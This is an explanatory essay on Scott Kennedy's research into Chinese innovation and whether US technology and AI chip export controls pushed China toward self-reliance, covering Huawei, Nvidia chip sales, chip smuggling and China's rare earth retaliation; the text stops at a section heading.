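# Scott Kennedy on China's Response to US Technology and AI Chip Controls

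## Kennedy's work and his measurements of Chinese innovation

Scott Kennedy is an American political scientist who studies how Chinese officials and companies deal with one another and with the world economy. He taught at Indiana University from 2000 to 2014 and founded a research centre there on Chinese politics and business. He published *The Business of Lobbying in China* in 2005. By June 2015 he had moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, where he now holds the Trustee Chair in Chinese Business and Economics.

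Kennedy (2026) relies heavily on fieldwork in China for *The Power of Innovation*. He has been travelling there for 38 years, including a trip in 2022 when pandemic rules still kept most foreign scholars out, and he spends much of his time there touring factories and interviewing executives, engineers and officials. He promises them anonymity, and they tell him things that published statistics don't show. For example, sources told him that Chinese airlines have no real interest in the Chinese-built jet they have ordered. The anonymity also means that other researchers can't check these claims with his sources. Alongside the interviews, he uses public statistics on spending, patents, trade and market share, which others can check.

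### The US controls

Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence for it. Some US rules restrict products, such as a class of chip that may not go to China, and others restrict buyers. The Entity List, kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US technology without a licence, which officials often presume they will refuse. By Kennedy's count, well over 1,000 of the almost 3,200 entries are Chinese. The number of separate Chinese companies is smaller, since Huawei and its subsidiaries alone account for 185 entries.

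The measures that matter most for Kennedy's work are these:

- **April 2018.** The Commerce Department cuts ZTE, a maker of telecoms equipment, off from its US suppliers. Kennedy counts this as an Entity List placement; the instrument was in fact a denial order, a blunter ban on a named company, and Washington lifted it that July.
- **May 2019.** Huawei goes on the Entity List.
- **October 2022.** Washington restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Foreign firms whose products rely on US technology have to comply as well, including the Dutch and Japanese companies that make much of the world's chipmaking equipment.
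- **October 2023.** Officials close gaps in the 2022 rules.
- **December 2024.** They tighten the rules again.

### Made in China 2025

Beijing's wish to make its own technology predates all of these measures. Chinese planners adopted "indigenous innovation" as a goal in 2006, and in May 2015 the government published Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade ten manufacturing sectors, including farm machinery, ships, robots, aircraft, new-energy vehicles and medicines. In a note CSIS published within days, Kennedy reported that the plan aimed to raise the domestic share of core components and materials to 40 percent by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. The targets apply to what goes into a product, so China could miss them even if it sold many finished cars or aircraft.

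In 2015 Kennedy judged the plan fairly favourably, as "much better conceived" than the 2006 programme, because it covered the whole manufacturing process, included traditional industries as well as glamorous ones, and gave market mechanisms more room. He saw it as a direct challenge to manufacturers in the United States, Europe and East Asia, but he expected multinational companies to gain too, since Chinese firms would need their components, technology and management to carry it out.

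The market-friendly part of that reading has become much less accurate. By 2026 Kennedy was describing a system in which decisions had moved from government ministries to party bodies and security concerns had displaced much ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The part about foreign components remains much more accurate, at least for aircraft.

### Three benchmarks, 2017 to 2026

Kennedy has assessed Chinese innovation three times, first in CSIS's *The Fat Tech Dragon*, published in August 2017. He compared China's inputs, chiefly money, with the resulting intellectual property and commercial performance, and checked the numbers against interviews in both countries. China was spending on research at an unprecedented rate and getting too little in return. He called this a low "metabolism", which explains the title. Chinese companies were gaining market share faster than they were inventing, and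 they earned more from new applications and business models than from new technology, partly because little of the funding went to basic research.

Kennedy judged China a "large" but "weak" holder of intellectual property because it had a great many patents, but they had little commercial value in licensing, mergers or lawsuits. In later work, he used World Bank figures showing that Chinese companies earned about $1.1 billion in licensing royalties from abroad in 2015, while US institutions earned $111.2 billion.

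The second benchmark, CSIS's *China’s Uneven High-Tech Drive* (2020), brought in other American and Chinese experts and looked closely at 5G, artificial intelligence and autonomous vehicles. It found a "highly uneven record", with substantial successes and major problems. The third benchmark, *The Power of Innovation* (March 2026), focused mainly on why some industries did well and others did not, which national totals could not explain.

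The national totals had changed considerably in the meantime. Most of the figures below come from the 2026 report, but Kennedy later updated the total research spending figure in *China's High-Tech Drive in 10 Charts*.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) spending, adjusted for prices | $32.9 billion (2000) | $1.03 trillion (2024); US $1.01 trillion |
| R&D as a share of GDP | 1.3% (2001–05 plan) | 2.7% (2021–25 plan) |
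| Share of world manufacturing value added | 8.5% (2004) | 28.0% (2024) |
| Licensing royalties from abroad | $1.1 billion (2015) | $10.1 billion (2024); US $169.5 billion |
| Rank in the Global Innovation Index | 43rd (2010) | 10th (2025) |

The price adjustment in the first row raises China's figure, because a researcher costs less in Wuhan than in Boston. At market exchange rates, the United States would still be well ahead. Even so, the table contradicts claims that China cannot innovate, which Kennedy says "no longer hold water".

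The Global Innovation Index, which the UN's intellectual property agency publishes with academic partners, ranks countries separately on innovation inputs and outputs. In 2025 China ranked 19th for inputs and 5th for outputs, whereas a "fat dragon" would rank higher for inputs than for outputs. But the output score relies on scientific papers and patents, and a government can raise the number of both more easily than it can make foreigners pay for them. Royalties from abroad are therefore a harder test. For every dollar of these that the United States earned, China earned about one cent in 2015 and about six cents in 2024. In 2024 China still paid out $45.8 billion in royalties, about four and a half times what it received. "Large but weak" remains a fair description, though China is less weak than it was.

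China now turns money into inventions and factories well enough, but these are not producing growth. Kennedy says improvements in total factor productivity (how much an economy gets out of a given amount of labour and capital) now contribute almost nothing to Chinese growth. He blames an inefficient financial system that piles up debt, continued favours to state-owned enterprises, and local officials who prop up failing firms, so that one industry after another ends up with too many factories. China spent 1.73 percent of GDP on industrial policy in 2019, compared with 0.39 percent in the United States, and wasted a good part of it.

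The planners seem to know this. China missed its target for R&D as a share of GDP in four consecutive five-year plans, from 2001 to 2020. In the last of those plans, officials added a new measure, the "science and technology progress contribution rate". Interviewees told Kennedy that it was chosen because it would show progress even if all that activity did not raise productivity.

Kennedy also notes that the official figure for high school enrolment, 87 percent of young people by 2015, leaves out rural children. Hundreds of millions of rural Chinese never finished high school. He draws here on Scott Rozelle, a Stanford economist with whom he wrote a 2025 article on how China's preoccupation with technology weighs on its economy. CSIS and Stanford also jointly run Big Data China, which brings academic research based on large datasets to policymakers. The rural figures matter for any forecast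 because a country can't fix the education of forty-year-olds in a year or two, as it can a subsidy programme.

### Four kinds of outcome

Kennedy sorts industries by whether Chinese firms succeeded and how their activity affected the global industry. Success means doing more research, upgrading their technology, and gaining exports and market share. He calls their activity conforming if it fit gradually into the global industry and disruptive if it upset the industry. Either subsidies or a better product can disrupt an industry.

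| Category | Definition | Industries |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming success | Chinese firms innovate effectively and create new openings for innovation and growth across the global industry | Pharmaceuticals, mobile phones, e-commerce, social media, medical equipment |
| Disruptive success | Chinese firms succeed commercially, but subsidies undermine the industry's cost structure, or new technology challenges its dominant platforms and business models | Electric vehicles, steel, aluminium, solar, wind, telecoms equipment |
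| Conforming failure | Chinese firms pursue genuine innovation but fail to advance in technology or in the market, and the global industry stays healthy | Commercial aircraft, advanced machine tools, healthcare services, education |
| Disruptive failure | Chinese firms fail to innovate or gain on foreign competitors, yet their behaviour harms the industry's development | Advanced semiconductors |

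Electric vehicles are China's great disruptive success, but that success did not come from Beijing's original plan for the car industry. From the mid-1980s Beijing paired large state-owned carmakers with foreign partners in the hope that they would absorb the technology. Instead, the state firms came to depend on their partners' engines and brands. Kennedy credits four later changes. First, private companies such as Geely and BYD pushed into the industry from the late 1990s, despite rules meant to keep them out. Second, policymakers turned to electric and hybrid cars in the mid-2000s, at the urging of Wan Gang, a science minister who had been an engineer at Audi. Third, the government provided at least $231 billion of support by the end of 2023 and required carmakers to sell a rising share of electric vehicles or buy credits from those that did. Fourth, technology companies such as Xiaomi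 and XPeng, which had little experience of cars and fewer habits to unlearn, entered the industry in the late 2010s.

Electric vehicles rose from about 5 percent of Chinese passenger car sales in 2019 to about 50 percent in 2024. Domestic firms held 37.2 percent of the Chinese car market in 2015, and by January to September 2025 their share had reached 64.8 percent. Government support per vehicle fell from $13,860 in 2018 to $4,764 in 2023, which suggests that the industry is becoming less dependent on subsidies. But total annual support rose over the same years, from $17.4 billion to $45.2 billion, because sales grew so fast. Foreign carmakers face both kinds of disruption at once, because Chinese cars are priced with the help of public money and are also in many respects better than the cars foreign firms had planned to build.

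China has had less success with commercial aircraft, despite giving them no less political attention. Chinese leaders have wanted a domestic airliner since the 1970s. In 2008 the government set up the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) to build a regional jet and then the C919, a single-aisle rival to the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. The first C919 reached an airline in December 2022, years late. By the end of 2024 COMAC had delivered 16, fewer than Boeing or Airbus builds in a month. Kennedy notes in his update that it delivered another 15 in 2025, against a target of 75. The C919 is assembled in China, but Kennedy cites an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group that found foreign suppliers provide 90 percent of its components and 72 percent of its avionics.

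Kennedy's explanation for China's weakness in commercial aircraft starts with the engine, which depends on thousands of patents and decades of experience with how metal blades behave at very high temperatures and altitudes. Aircraft also sell in much smaller numbers than cars. Carmakers sell tens of millions of cars a year worldwide, so they can release a mediocre model and fix it after customers complain. Airlines buy aircraft in the low thousands, and a defect may cause a crash. The companies are also poorly suited to the work. COMAC is a state-owned enterprise with military roots, and interviewees told Kennedy that it hires hundreds of foreign experts but keeps them apart from their Chinese colleagues and gives them little say. Finally, American and European regulators decide which aircraft most of the world will accept, and in 2020 the US government put China's main jet-engine maker on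 the Entity List.

Kennedy calls COMAC's failure "conforming" because it hurts nobody else. Chinese airlines still buy from Airbus and will probably return to Boeing. He also describes conforming failures as ordinary "creative destruction", but this doesn't fit COMAC well. A private company with its record would probably have gone bankrupt by now, and the Chinese state won't let that happen to COMAC.

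The table leaves out artificial intelligence, which is an awkward omission because AI chips have been the main target of the controls since 2022. Elsewhere in the report, Kennedy calls China a peer of the United States in AI, which suggests that AI belongs in one of the success boxes but doesn't establish which one.

### Do the categories predict anything?

Kennedy expects the unevenness in Chinese innovation to last, and he gives conditions that should also apply to industries he has not studied. China does well where the technology is moderately difficult, where firms can learn in small steps and where scale lowers costs. It also does well where foreign companies will share what they know, as in pharmaceuticals, or have neglected a technology they invented, as with electric cars. It struggles where production runs are short and the leading companies guard their advantage.

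A weakness of Kennedy's conditions is that he worked them out after seeing the results. By his own account, nobody would have predicted the rise of Chinese pharmaceuticals two decades ago, and the transformation of the car industry looked entirely unlikely even five years ago. Someone using his conditions in 2010 might have noticed all the Chinese scientists working at Western drug companies, but would still have had to guess that regulators would speed up approvals, strengthen patents and make room for private firms. His four categories can't be used to predict when a government will do that.

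The labels are also less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Semiconductors count as disruptive partly because of restrictions and subsidies by the United States and other governments, though the definition covers only the behaviour of Chinese firms. Pharmaceuticals count as a success because China is finding new drugs so quickly. The number of novel chemical drugs approved for clinical trials there rose from 493 in 2019 to 1,247 in 2024. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* rates biomedicine and medical devices "weak" on two measures and "mixed" on two others. Both assessments can be right, because a country may be good at discovering medicines and still import many of those it uses, and Rhodium was grading a plan that aimed to end that kind of dependence.

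Robert Atkinson, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, looks at similar statistics and expects much larger Chinese gains. In *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries*, Atkinson (2024) judged China to be leading or level in nuclear power and in electric vehicles and batteries, and behind "for now" in robotics, chemicals, biopharmaceuticals and AI. He thought Chinese firms would probably equal or surpass Western ones in many industries within a decade or so. He reasons that designing a chip or a drug costs a great deal but making another copy costs little, so a company that loses sales has less to spend on research, and then loses more sales. A Chinese firm that starts by copying cheaply can therefore win the market first and the technological lead later. In 2020, China already led world production in seven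 of the ten advanced industries that ITIF tracks. Atkinson allows that China might stall, and one of his closing scenarios is "Japanification".

Atkinson treats China's lag in an industry as mostly a matter of time. Kennedy, who names ITIF's index among the studies he disputes, thinks that some lags result from how Chinese institutions interact with a particular industry, and that time alone will not close them.

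Assessments of Made in China 2025 don't settle how successful China has been. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025*, written for Congress, credits China with meeting or beating many of its targets and making significant gains in most of the areas where it fell short. Rhodium Group's *Assessing Made in China 2025* (2025) found that Chinese firms had taken market share from established foreign companies in every targeted sector, but that China still depended heavily on foreigners for medicines, high-end machine tools, commercial aircraft and the most advanced chips. The commission mostly measured the progress China had made, while Rhodium's second finding concerns the gaps that remain. Apart from medicines, Rhodium's list of those gaps is similar to Kennedy's list of failures.

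Recent developments give some support to both Atkinson and Kennedy. In 2024 Atkinson judged that China trailed in biopharmaceuticals and AI, among other industries. By 2026 Kennedy judged that it was gaining quickly in biopharmaceuticals and level in AI. They used different yardsticks, so comparing their judgments doesn't measure China's progress, but the shift fits Atkinson's view. Aircraft still support Kennedy's view. He considers several ways China might overcome its problems there (more subsidies, letting in private firms, shutting out Boeing and Airbus, a new technology such as electric flight) and thinks none of them is likely to work. The next hard evidence will probably come from the CJ-1000, a Chinese engine meant to replace the C919's Western ones. According to news reports that he cites, China wants to certify it by 2027 and have it in commercial use by 2030. Kennedy expects delay,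 since the country's aviation industry has missed every deadline it has set.

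## Did US controls push China toward self-reliance?

Kennedy thinks US controls did push China toward self-reliance. He made the case most fully in *How America's War on Chinese Tech Backfired* (*Foreign Affairs*, 26 November 2024). He argues that Beijing at first wanted Chinese companies to win a larger share of world markets. Officials then learned from US restrictions that they could lose access to foreign technology at short notice, so they turned to replacing whole supply chains, an effort nicknamed "Delete A", where the A stands for American technology. Private companies eventually adopted the same goal.

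The argument depends mostly on private companies. Chinese officials had wanted home-grown technology since at least 2006, but they lacked willing customers. Kennedy writes in his 2026 report that many Chinese firms were "grudging partners" in self-reliance while better foreign technology was on sale in China. A phone maker that chose a worse Chinese chip out of patriotism would have lost sales to competitors that didn't. Washington removed this reason to avoid Chinese chips when it cut off the better foreign ones.

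Kennedy acknowledges that the controls hurt. In 2024 he counted about 850 Chinese names on the Entity List. Chinese companies had lost access to advanced chips, chip factories had lower yields (the share of chips on each wafer that work), and AI firms were struggling to train models. One executive told him that his firm had gone from "cooks in the kitchen to farmers in the field", meaning that it used to rely on other companies for its inputs and now had to make them itself.

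That remark describes both harm to China and a push toward self-reliance. The harm is immediate, while any benefit comes later and only if the push succeeds. Kennedy could therefore be right about how the controls changed Chinese motives but wrong that they backfired.

### Huawei

Huawei is his main example. In December 2018, after Canada arrested the company's finance chief at Washington's request, he wrote a newspaper column under a headline saying that the arrest "should not push China to rely more on home-grown technology". By July 2020 he thought US policy was pushing China in that direction. In *Washington's China policy has lost its Wei*, a CSIS brief, Kennedy (2020) objected to Huawei's placement on the Entity List and to a May 2020 rule that followed. The rule required contract chipmakers anywhere in the world that used US equipment to get Washington's approval before making chips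 designed by HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary. It mainly affected Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, which earned 12 percent of its revenue from Huawei.

Kennedy wrote that Huawei had stolen intellectual property and broken sanctions on Iran, and he thought a ban on its equipment in Western 5G networks might be entirely justified. But he objected to cutting off its supply of components, which he saw as an attempt to weaken a competitor. He wrote that China's chip industry was several generations behind but "more likely to advance when deprived of external supplies".

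He was right that Huawei would survive, but he misjudged where the controls would hurt it. That same month, in CSIS's *America's Huawei Challenges*, he and his colleague Shining Tan reasoned that even if governments squeezed Huawei's network equipment business, its other products could be a "lifeline". The phone business looked safer. Consumer products brought in more than 54 percent of Huawei's revenue in 2019, and in the second quarter of 2020 the company shipped over 55 million phones and overtook Samsung as the world's largest seller. But the phone business collapsed because high-end phones need very advanced chips, and TSMC could no longer make Huawei's. Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020, and its total revenue fell by almost 29 percent in 2021.

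Huawei's recovery took about three years. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Apple's top phone that autumn used a 3-nanometre processor, and a smaller number generally means a denser and more efficient chip. In 2024 Huawei reported revenue of 862 billion yuan, close to its 2020 peak of 891 billion. It also designs the Ascend series of AI chips, which Kennedy considers the most serious recent Chinese challenge to Nvidia, the dominant American company in that market.

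This is good evidence for his claim about private firms. When Huawei could buy from the world's best chipmaker, it had little reason to have its best designs made in SMIC's inferior factories. After 2020 it had hardly any other option. But Huawei was unusual in having almost 200,000 employees, a great deal of state support, and a subsidiary that was already designing advanced chips before Washington acted. A smaller firm cut off in the same way might have closed.

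### Chips since October 2022

The October 2022 controls applied to an entire industry, so they provide a broader test. An industry source in China told Kennedy that nobody used to be able to compare the two countries' chip industries, but now people talk about how many years or months China is behind. Kennedy agrees that there has been progress and calls it "a direct result of U.S. pressure since 2018". He still classes advanced semiconductors as a failure because he thinks the gap at the leading edge matters more than the gains.

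Kennedy's evidence for the gap is fairly strong. SMIC was the world's third-largest contract chipmaker by mid-2025, with 6 percent of the market, but analysts place it two to three generations behind TSMC. Its yield is reportedly 20 to 40 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. At those rates, SMIC has to process two to five times as many wafers to get the same number of working chips. It also can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Kennedy believes it will not get below 7 nanometres without them.

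AI chip designers depend on those same factories. Alibaba's chip subsidiary produced 100,000 chips in 2025. Cambricon has a chip that is useful for running AI models but not for training them. Kennedy expects these companies and Huawei to compete for limited Chinese production capacity. US chip firms spend 17.7 percent of their sales on research, compared with 9.2 percent for Chinese firms.

China has done better with memory chips and with older "legacy" chips of 28 nanometres and above. Yangtze Memory, founded in 2016, now makes storage chips with more than 232 layers, which brings it closer to the South Korean leaders Samsung and SK Hynix. It made this progress while US controls limited its access to equipment. China has also funded the industry heavily, spending about $142 billion on industrial policy for semiconductors from 2014 to 2023.

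Kennedy holds that the controls made China try harder to become self-reliant and also made it harder for China to succeed. "Backfired" implies that the extra effort outweighed the extra difficulty, but his own chapter suggests that so far it has not for the most advanced chips.

The damage Kennedy expected to the US chip industry hasn't appeared either. In 2020 he predicted that it would gradually lose its dominance, and cited a Boston Consulting Group forecast that full decoupling would cut the US share of the world market to 30 percent and raise China's from 3 percent to 31. The US share has instead risen, from 44.5 percent when he wrote to 50.4 percent in his 2026 report, which puts Chinese firms at 4.5 percent. This is an imperfect test of his forecast, because full decoupling never happened and the AI boom has greatly helped Nvidia.

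Kennedy's 2020 prediction that Beijing would replace American suppliers with European, South Korean and Japanese ones also failed, but in a way that supports his argument. The Netherlands and Japan adopted related controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, which left Chinese companies with fewer foreign alternatives and more reason to buy at home.

### Would China have done it anyway?

When a US official once asked Kennedy whether China would have done all this regardless of what Washington did, he said no. In his 2026 report he is more careful, writing that China had already set the goal of greater self-reliance and taken many steps toward it, but that Western restrictions "clearly accelerated" the effort and showed Beijing which technologies to work on.

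The best evidence against the flat "no" comes from Kennedy's own think tank, CSIS. In *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, Gregory Allen examined Beijing's response to the October 2022 controls. A senior US official told CSIS that, on a scale of one to ten, China's effort to remove American and allied technology from its chip supply chain was "already an eleven" before those controls. If that is right, the controls can't have added much to China's determination.

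The order of events helps to sort out the disagreement. The dates below come from Allen's and Kennedy's work.

| Period | US action | Chinese action |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | None comparable | Beijing launches a $21 billion national chip fund; a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025 aims to have "basically achieved" import replacement in key industries by 2025 |
| 2018 | Ban on US sales to ZTE (April) | A science ministry newspaper describes 35 "chokepoint" technologies that foreigners control (July) |
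| 2019 | Huawei goes on the Entity List (May) | A second round adds $35 billion to the chip fund |
| 2020 | Controls reach foreign-made chips for Huawei (May) | The State Council's Document No. 8 exempts most chip firms from most import duties and profit taxes (July); party leaders make technological self-sufficiency a "strategic pillar" (October) |
| 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and equipment (October) | Muted at first |
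| 2024 | Controls tightened again (December) | A third round of the chip fund, $47.5 billion (mid-year) |
| 2025 | H20 exports halted (April), then allowed (August) | The proposal for the next five-year plan calls for advances across entire supply chains (October) |

The top row is a problem for Kennedy's starting point. He describes Made in China 2025 as an attempt to raise China's position within international supply chains, and says self-reliance became an explicit goal in the five-year plan for 2021–25. But a government that sets domestic-content targets and plans to replace imports in key industries wants more than market share. Beijing was already seeking self-reliance before the controls, though companies had not yet done much to comply.

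The events of 2018 fit Kennedy's argument much better. ZTE could not build its products without American chips, and within months it went from healthy profits to near bankruptcy. President Trump rescued it at the personal request of Xi Jinping, China's leader. That November, Xi said that unilateralism and protectionism were "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance". Chinese technology companies began stockpiling chips and chipmaking equipment far beyond their current needs, with heavy state financing, and foreign chip executives began calling these purchases "non-market demand". The state shifted its subsidies from the most profitable opportunities to China's worst dependencies. In a CSIS report, Allen concludes that the ZTE affair and related US measures turned chip independence from something nice to have into an urgent matter of national security.

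Allen's "eleven" is therefore evidence against the idea that the October 2022 controls changed China's course, but not against the idea that earlier US controls did, because Allen traces much of that intensity to the ZTE ban. Kennedy could keep most of his claim if he applied it to the measures of 2018 and 2019. Foreign Affairs' *Why Blacklisting Huawei Could Backfire* supports that version of the claim, and it appeared during Trump's first term, so its judgment wasn't made in hindsight. It reported that the ZTE and Huawei measures had created a powerful new consensus in China for self-reliance, a slogan the technology industry had taken up only reluctantly.

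But if the decisive shock came in 2018, most of the harm from provoking China was already done by 2022, and further controls added less to it than Kennedy's argument suggests. Allen explicitly draws this conclusion. He thinks the Biden administration could no longer talk China out of pursuing self-reliance and so had to make sure the effort failed.

It is also not certain which US policy is to blame. Washington punished ZTE for selling equipment containing US technology to Iran, then for breaking the resulting settlement, which included a $1.2 billion penalty, and making false statements about it. A US government that did not want to hold back Chinese technology might have done the same, and Chinese leaders might have learned the same lesson. Xi also had good reason to present a policy he already favoured as forced on him by foreigners, so the stockpiles, which cost money, are better evidence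 than the speeches.

Kennedy's "no" is too strong as a statement about what Beijing wanted, but it is probably right about speed and about companies such as Huawei. It's hard to see why Huawei would have left TSMC for SMIC if it had been free to stay.

### The Nvidia chips that Beijing turned away

If controls drive self-reliance, relaxing them might slow it. Washington roughly tried this in 2025 with the H20, a weakened AI chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules. The Trump administration halted its export in April and allowed it again in August. In September, the Chinese government banned Chinese firms from buying Nvidia products, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, described a narrower ban covering the H20 and a second weakened chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

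On 8 December Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. Within days his AI adviser, David Sacks, complained that "they're rejecting our chips", according to Commersant's *China to limit access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite Trump export approval*. Sacks was relying on a news article he had seen that day, so his remark is weak evidence of what Beijing had decided. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) pointed out, though, that Chinese officials could approve imports selectively, or let a company buy American chips only if it also bought Chinese ones.

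Some Chinese analysts wanted the H200's computing power immediately, while others feared a return to dependence. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy* offers a good argument for caution, which is that the sudden halt of April 2025 had left firms that built their systems around the H20 exposed. Kennedy's theory predicts such hesitation, because a supplier that has cut a customer off is less attractive even after it starts selling again. CSIS's list of his publications, which runs to April 2026, includes no title about either chip, so this application of his theory is not his own.

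A simpler explanation for the same events is that Beijing wants Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips whatever Washington does. ITIF argues that US restrictions hasten China's rise, but also says Beijing rejected the H20 mainly to support its domestic champions. Beijing could have that motive without any US controls. On this view, the controls matter because they shield Chinese chipmakers from competition as a Chinese tariff would, leaving Huawei with customers who might have preferred Nvidia. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* likewise argues that denying China American chips will make it better at producing its own.

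The refusal shows that Washington can't easily restore China's dependence by offering to sell again, but it doesn't show which motive came first. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, moved toward Huawei chips in 2026, but it might have done so either because it distrusted American supply or because its government wanted it to.

### The dispute of November 2026

The argument then shifted from chips that Washington allowed to chips it had banned. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports of an alleged Chinese intelligence operation targeting him, but he was back in the job by early December. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity had ended up in China. That is roughly a million chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the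 servers and cooling. On 3 December, senators questioned Huang about how the chips got there. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, examined the questions the hearing left unanswered.

An inflow of this size casts doubt on the claim that Chinese companies have made self-reliance their own goal. A company fully committed to that goal would not seek out banned American chips. More likely, many firms want the best available chip now and a Chinese fallback for the future. The inflow also makes China's progress in AI harder to interpret. Some of that progress may rest on banned American hardware, so neither supporters nor critics of the controls can treat it as clear evidence of what cutting China off does.

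Kennedy does not appear to have commented publicly on the affair, but others soon argued his side. Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, warned that sweeping new restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors, and preferred targeted enforcement. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, went further and claimed that the controls only help Beijing's push for self-sufficiency. But he also wrote that Chinese officials would rather accept worse chips for a time than depend permanently on the United States. If so, selling them more chips is unlikely to change their minds. The Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) also predicted a faster shift to domestic chips, but the Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and would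 be expected to call US pressure futile.

The political mood in Washington moved the other way. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused the government of protecting loopholes for China to exploit. Allen, who had worked on AI weapons at the Pentagon, said advanced American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*, 2026). That danger would remain even if Kennedy were entirely right about Chinese motives. Emily Harding, another of Kennedy's CSIS colleagues, said some policymakers felt misled by the argument that selling chips to China would hold back its domestic industry (EconoTimes, *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*, 2026). By 4 December the Commerce Department had issued a new rule, and more legislation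 was on the way.

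## China's retaliation and bargaining power

For about seven months after the US controls of October 2022, Beijing mostly accepted the loss of foreign technology while its diplomats threatened consequences. In 2023 it punished an American chip company and began to restrict exports of minerals that other countries need. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and by that autumn Washington had agreed to a truce. China can hurt American companies within weeks by retaliating, while becoming self-reliant will take it many years.

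### Micron, gallium and germanium

The first big target was Micron, the leading US producer of memory chips. After a cybersecurity review, Chinese regulators in late May 2023 banned purchases of its chips for critical infrastructure. The regulators cited only security, but Allen (2023) reported that Chinese diplomats privately admitted the ban was retaliation for the October 2022 controls. The ban covered only part of Micron's $3.3 billion in annual sales in China. Micron was also a fairly safe company to punish, because Chinese buyers could get memory chips from South Korea or Yangtze Memory.

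Chinese antitrust officials also held up mergers involving US chip companies that sold in China. Intel's $5.4 billion purchase of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli chipmaker, was six months behind schedule by mid-2023, and Intel abandoned it that August. The US tightened its chip rules in October despite this retaliation.

In July 2023 Beijing announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, would need a licence. Unlike a ban, a licence requirement lets officials approve, delay or refuse each shipment, so buyers can't be sure that the next delivery will arrive. Beijing can restrict supplies to one country while supplying another, without changing the law. It can also loosen the restrictions before its customers build their own supply.

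Allen thought these licences were a warning. Gallium and germanium are by-products of mining for other metals, such as aluminium and zinc, so companies outside China could start selling them, and several chip firms expected no material effect. He defended the Biden administration's belief that it had "escalation dominance", meaning that China could hurt the United States only by hurting itself more. He accepted that a ban on rare earths would be far more painful, but argued that the United States and its allies could replace Chinese minerals much more easily than China could replace their chipmaking equipment.

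### Why processing matters more than ore

Many countries have rare earth ore, but far fewer can refine it or turn the metal into magnets. According to Allen, China had more than 60 percent of the world's mining capacity in 2023 and more than 80 percent of its refining capacity. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2026) puts China's share of magnet manufacturing at over 90 percent. Carmakers need magnets rather than ore, so a new mine in another country does little to reduce dependence on China if the ore still has to be refined there.

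Allen may still be right about the long run. But a refinery takes years to build, while a car factory without magnets can stop within weeks, so the side with better long-term alternatives can still lose a short confrontation.

### The rare earth controls of 2025

In April 2025, as the two governments raised tariffs on each other, China began requiring export licences for heavy rare earths and permanent magnets. Heidi Crebo-Rediker, a minerals specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), said in CFR's briefing for journalists, *Making Sense of the Trump-Xi Summit*, that the restrictions almost halted car manufacturing in the United States and Europe that spring. The same materials go into medical scanners, semiconductors and missiles.

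In October 2025 Beijing greatly expanded the controls to cover more rare earths and the technology and know-how for processing them. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) also lists industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology among the affected items. Crebo-Rediker said China had designed these rules much like Washington's, to apply to companies and their suppliers anywhere in the world. The United States had used the same method in 2020 to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips in Taiwan.

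Later that autumn Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed a truce that capped tariffs for a year and suspended some export controls on both sides. China suspended most of its October controls, the broadest it had threatened, but kept the earlier ones, including the April licences on magnets and heavy rare earths that had nearly stopped car factories. Those licences still applied in May 2026, according to Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026).

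The April measures came during a tariff fight, and Washington might have provoked them even without restricting chips, so it would be wrong to attribute all of this harm to US technology controls.

### Was Beijing right to be confident?

Kennedy published *Why Beijing Thinks It Can Beat Trump* in *Foreign Policy* in April 2025, the month US tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Beijing's confidence looked bold because China had sold the United States $297.1 billion more in goods than it bought in 2024, so it had more sales to lose and fewer imports to tax in return.

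Chinese leaders had good reason to be confident. Within seven months, Trump had apparently agreed to limit new tariffs on China to a total of 20 percent. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, told the CFR briefing that the trade war stopped largely because China exploited its control of rare earths. China also found other customers for its goods. Its trade surplus with the world exceeded $1.2 trillion in 2025, even though its surplus with the United States fell by about a third.

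"Beat" is still too strong a word, because China continued to face higher tariffs than before and the October 2022 controls remained in place. Some of its later relief came from the Supreme Court, which struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. China showed that it could make Washington stop escalating, but not that it could make Washington give up the measures already in place.

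### "A grand bargain for China"

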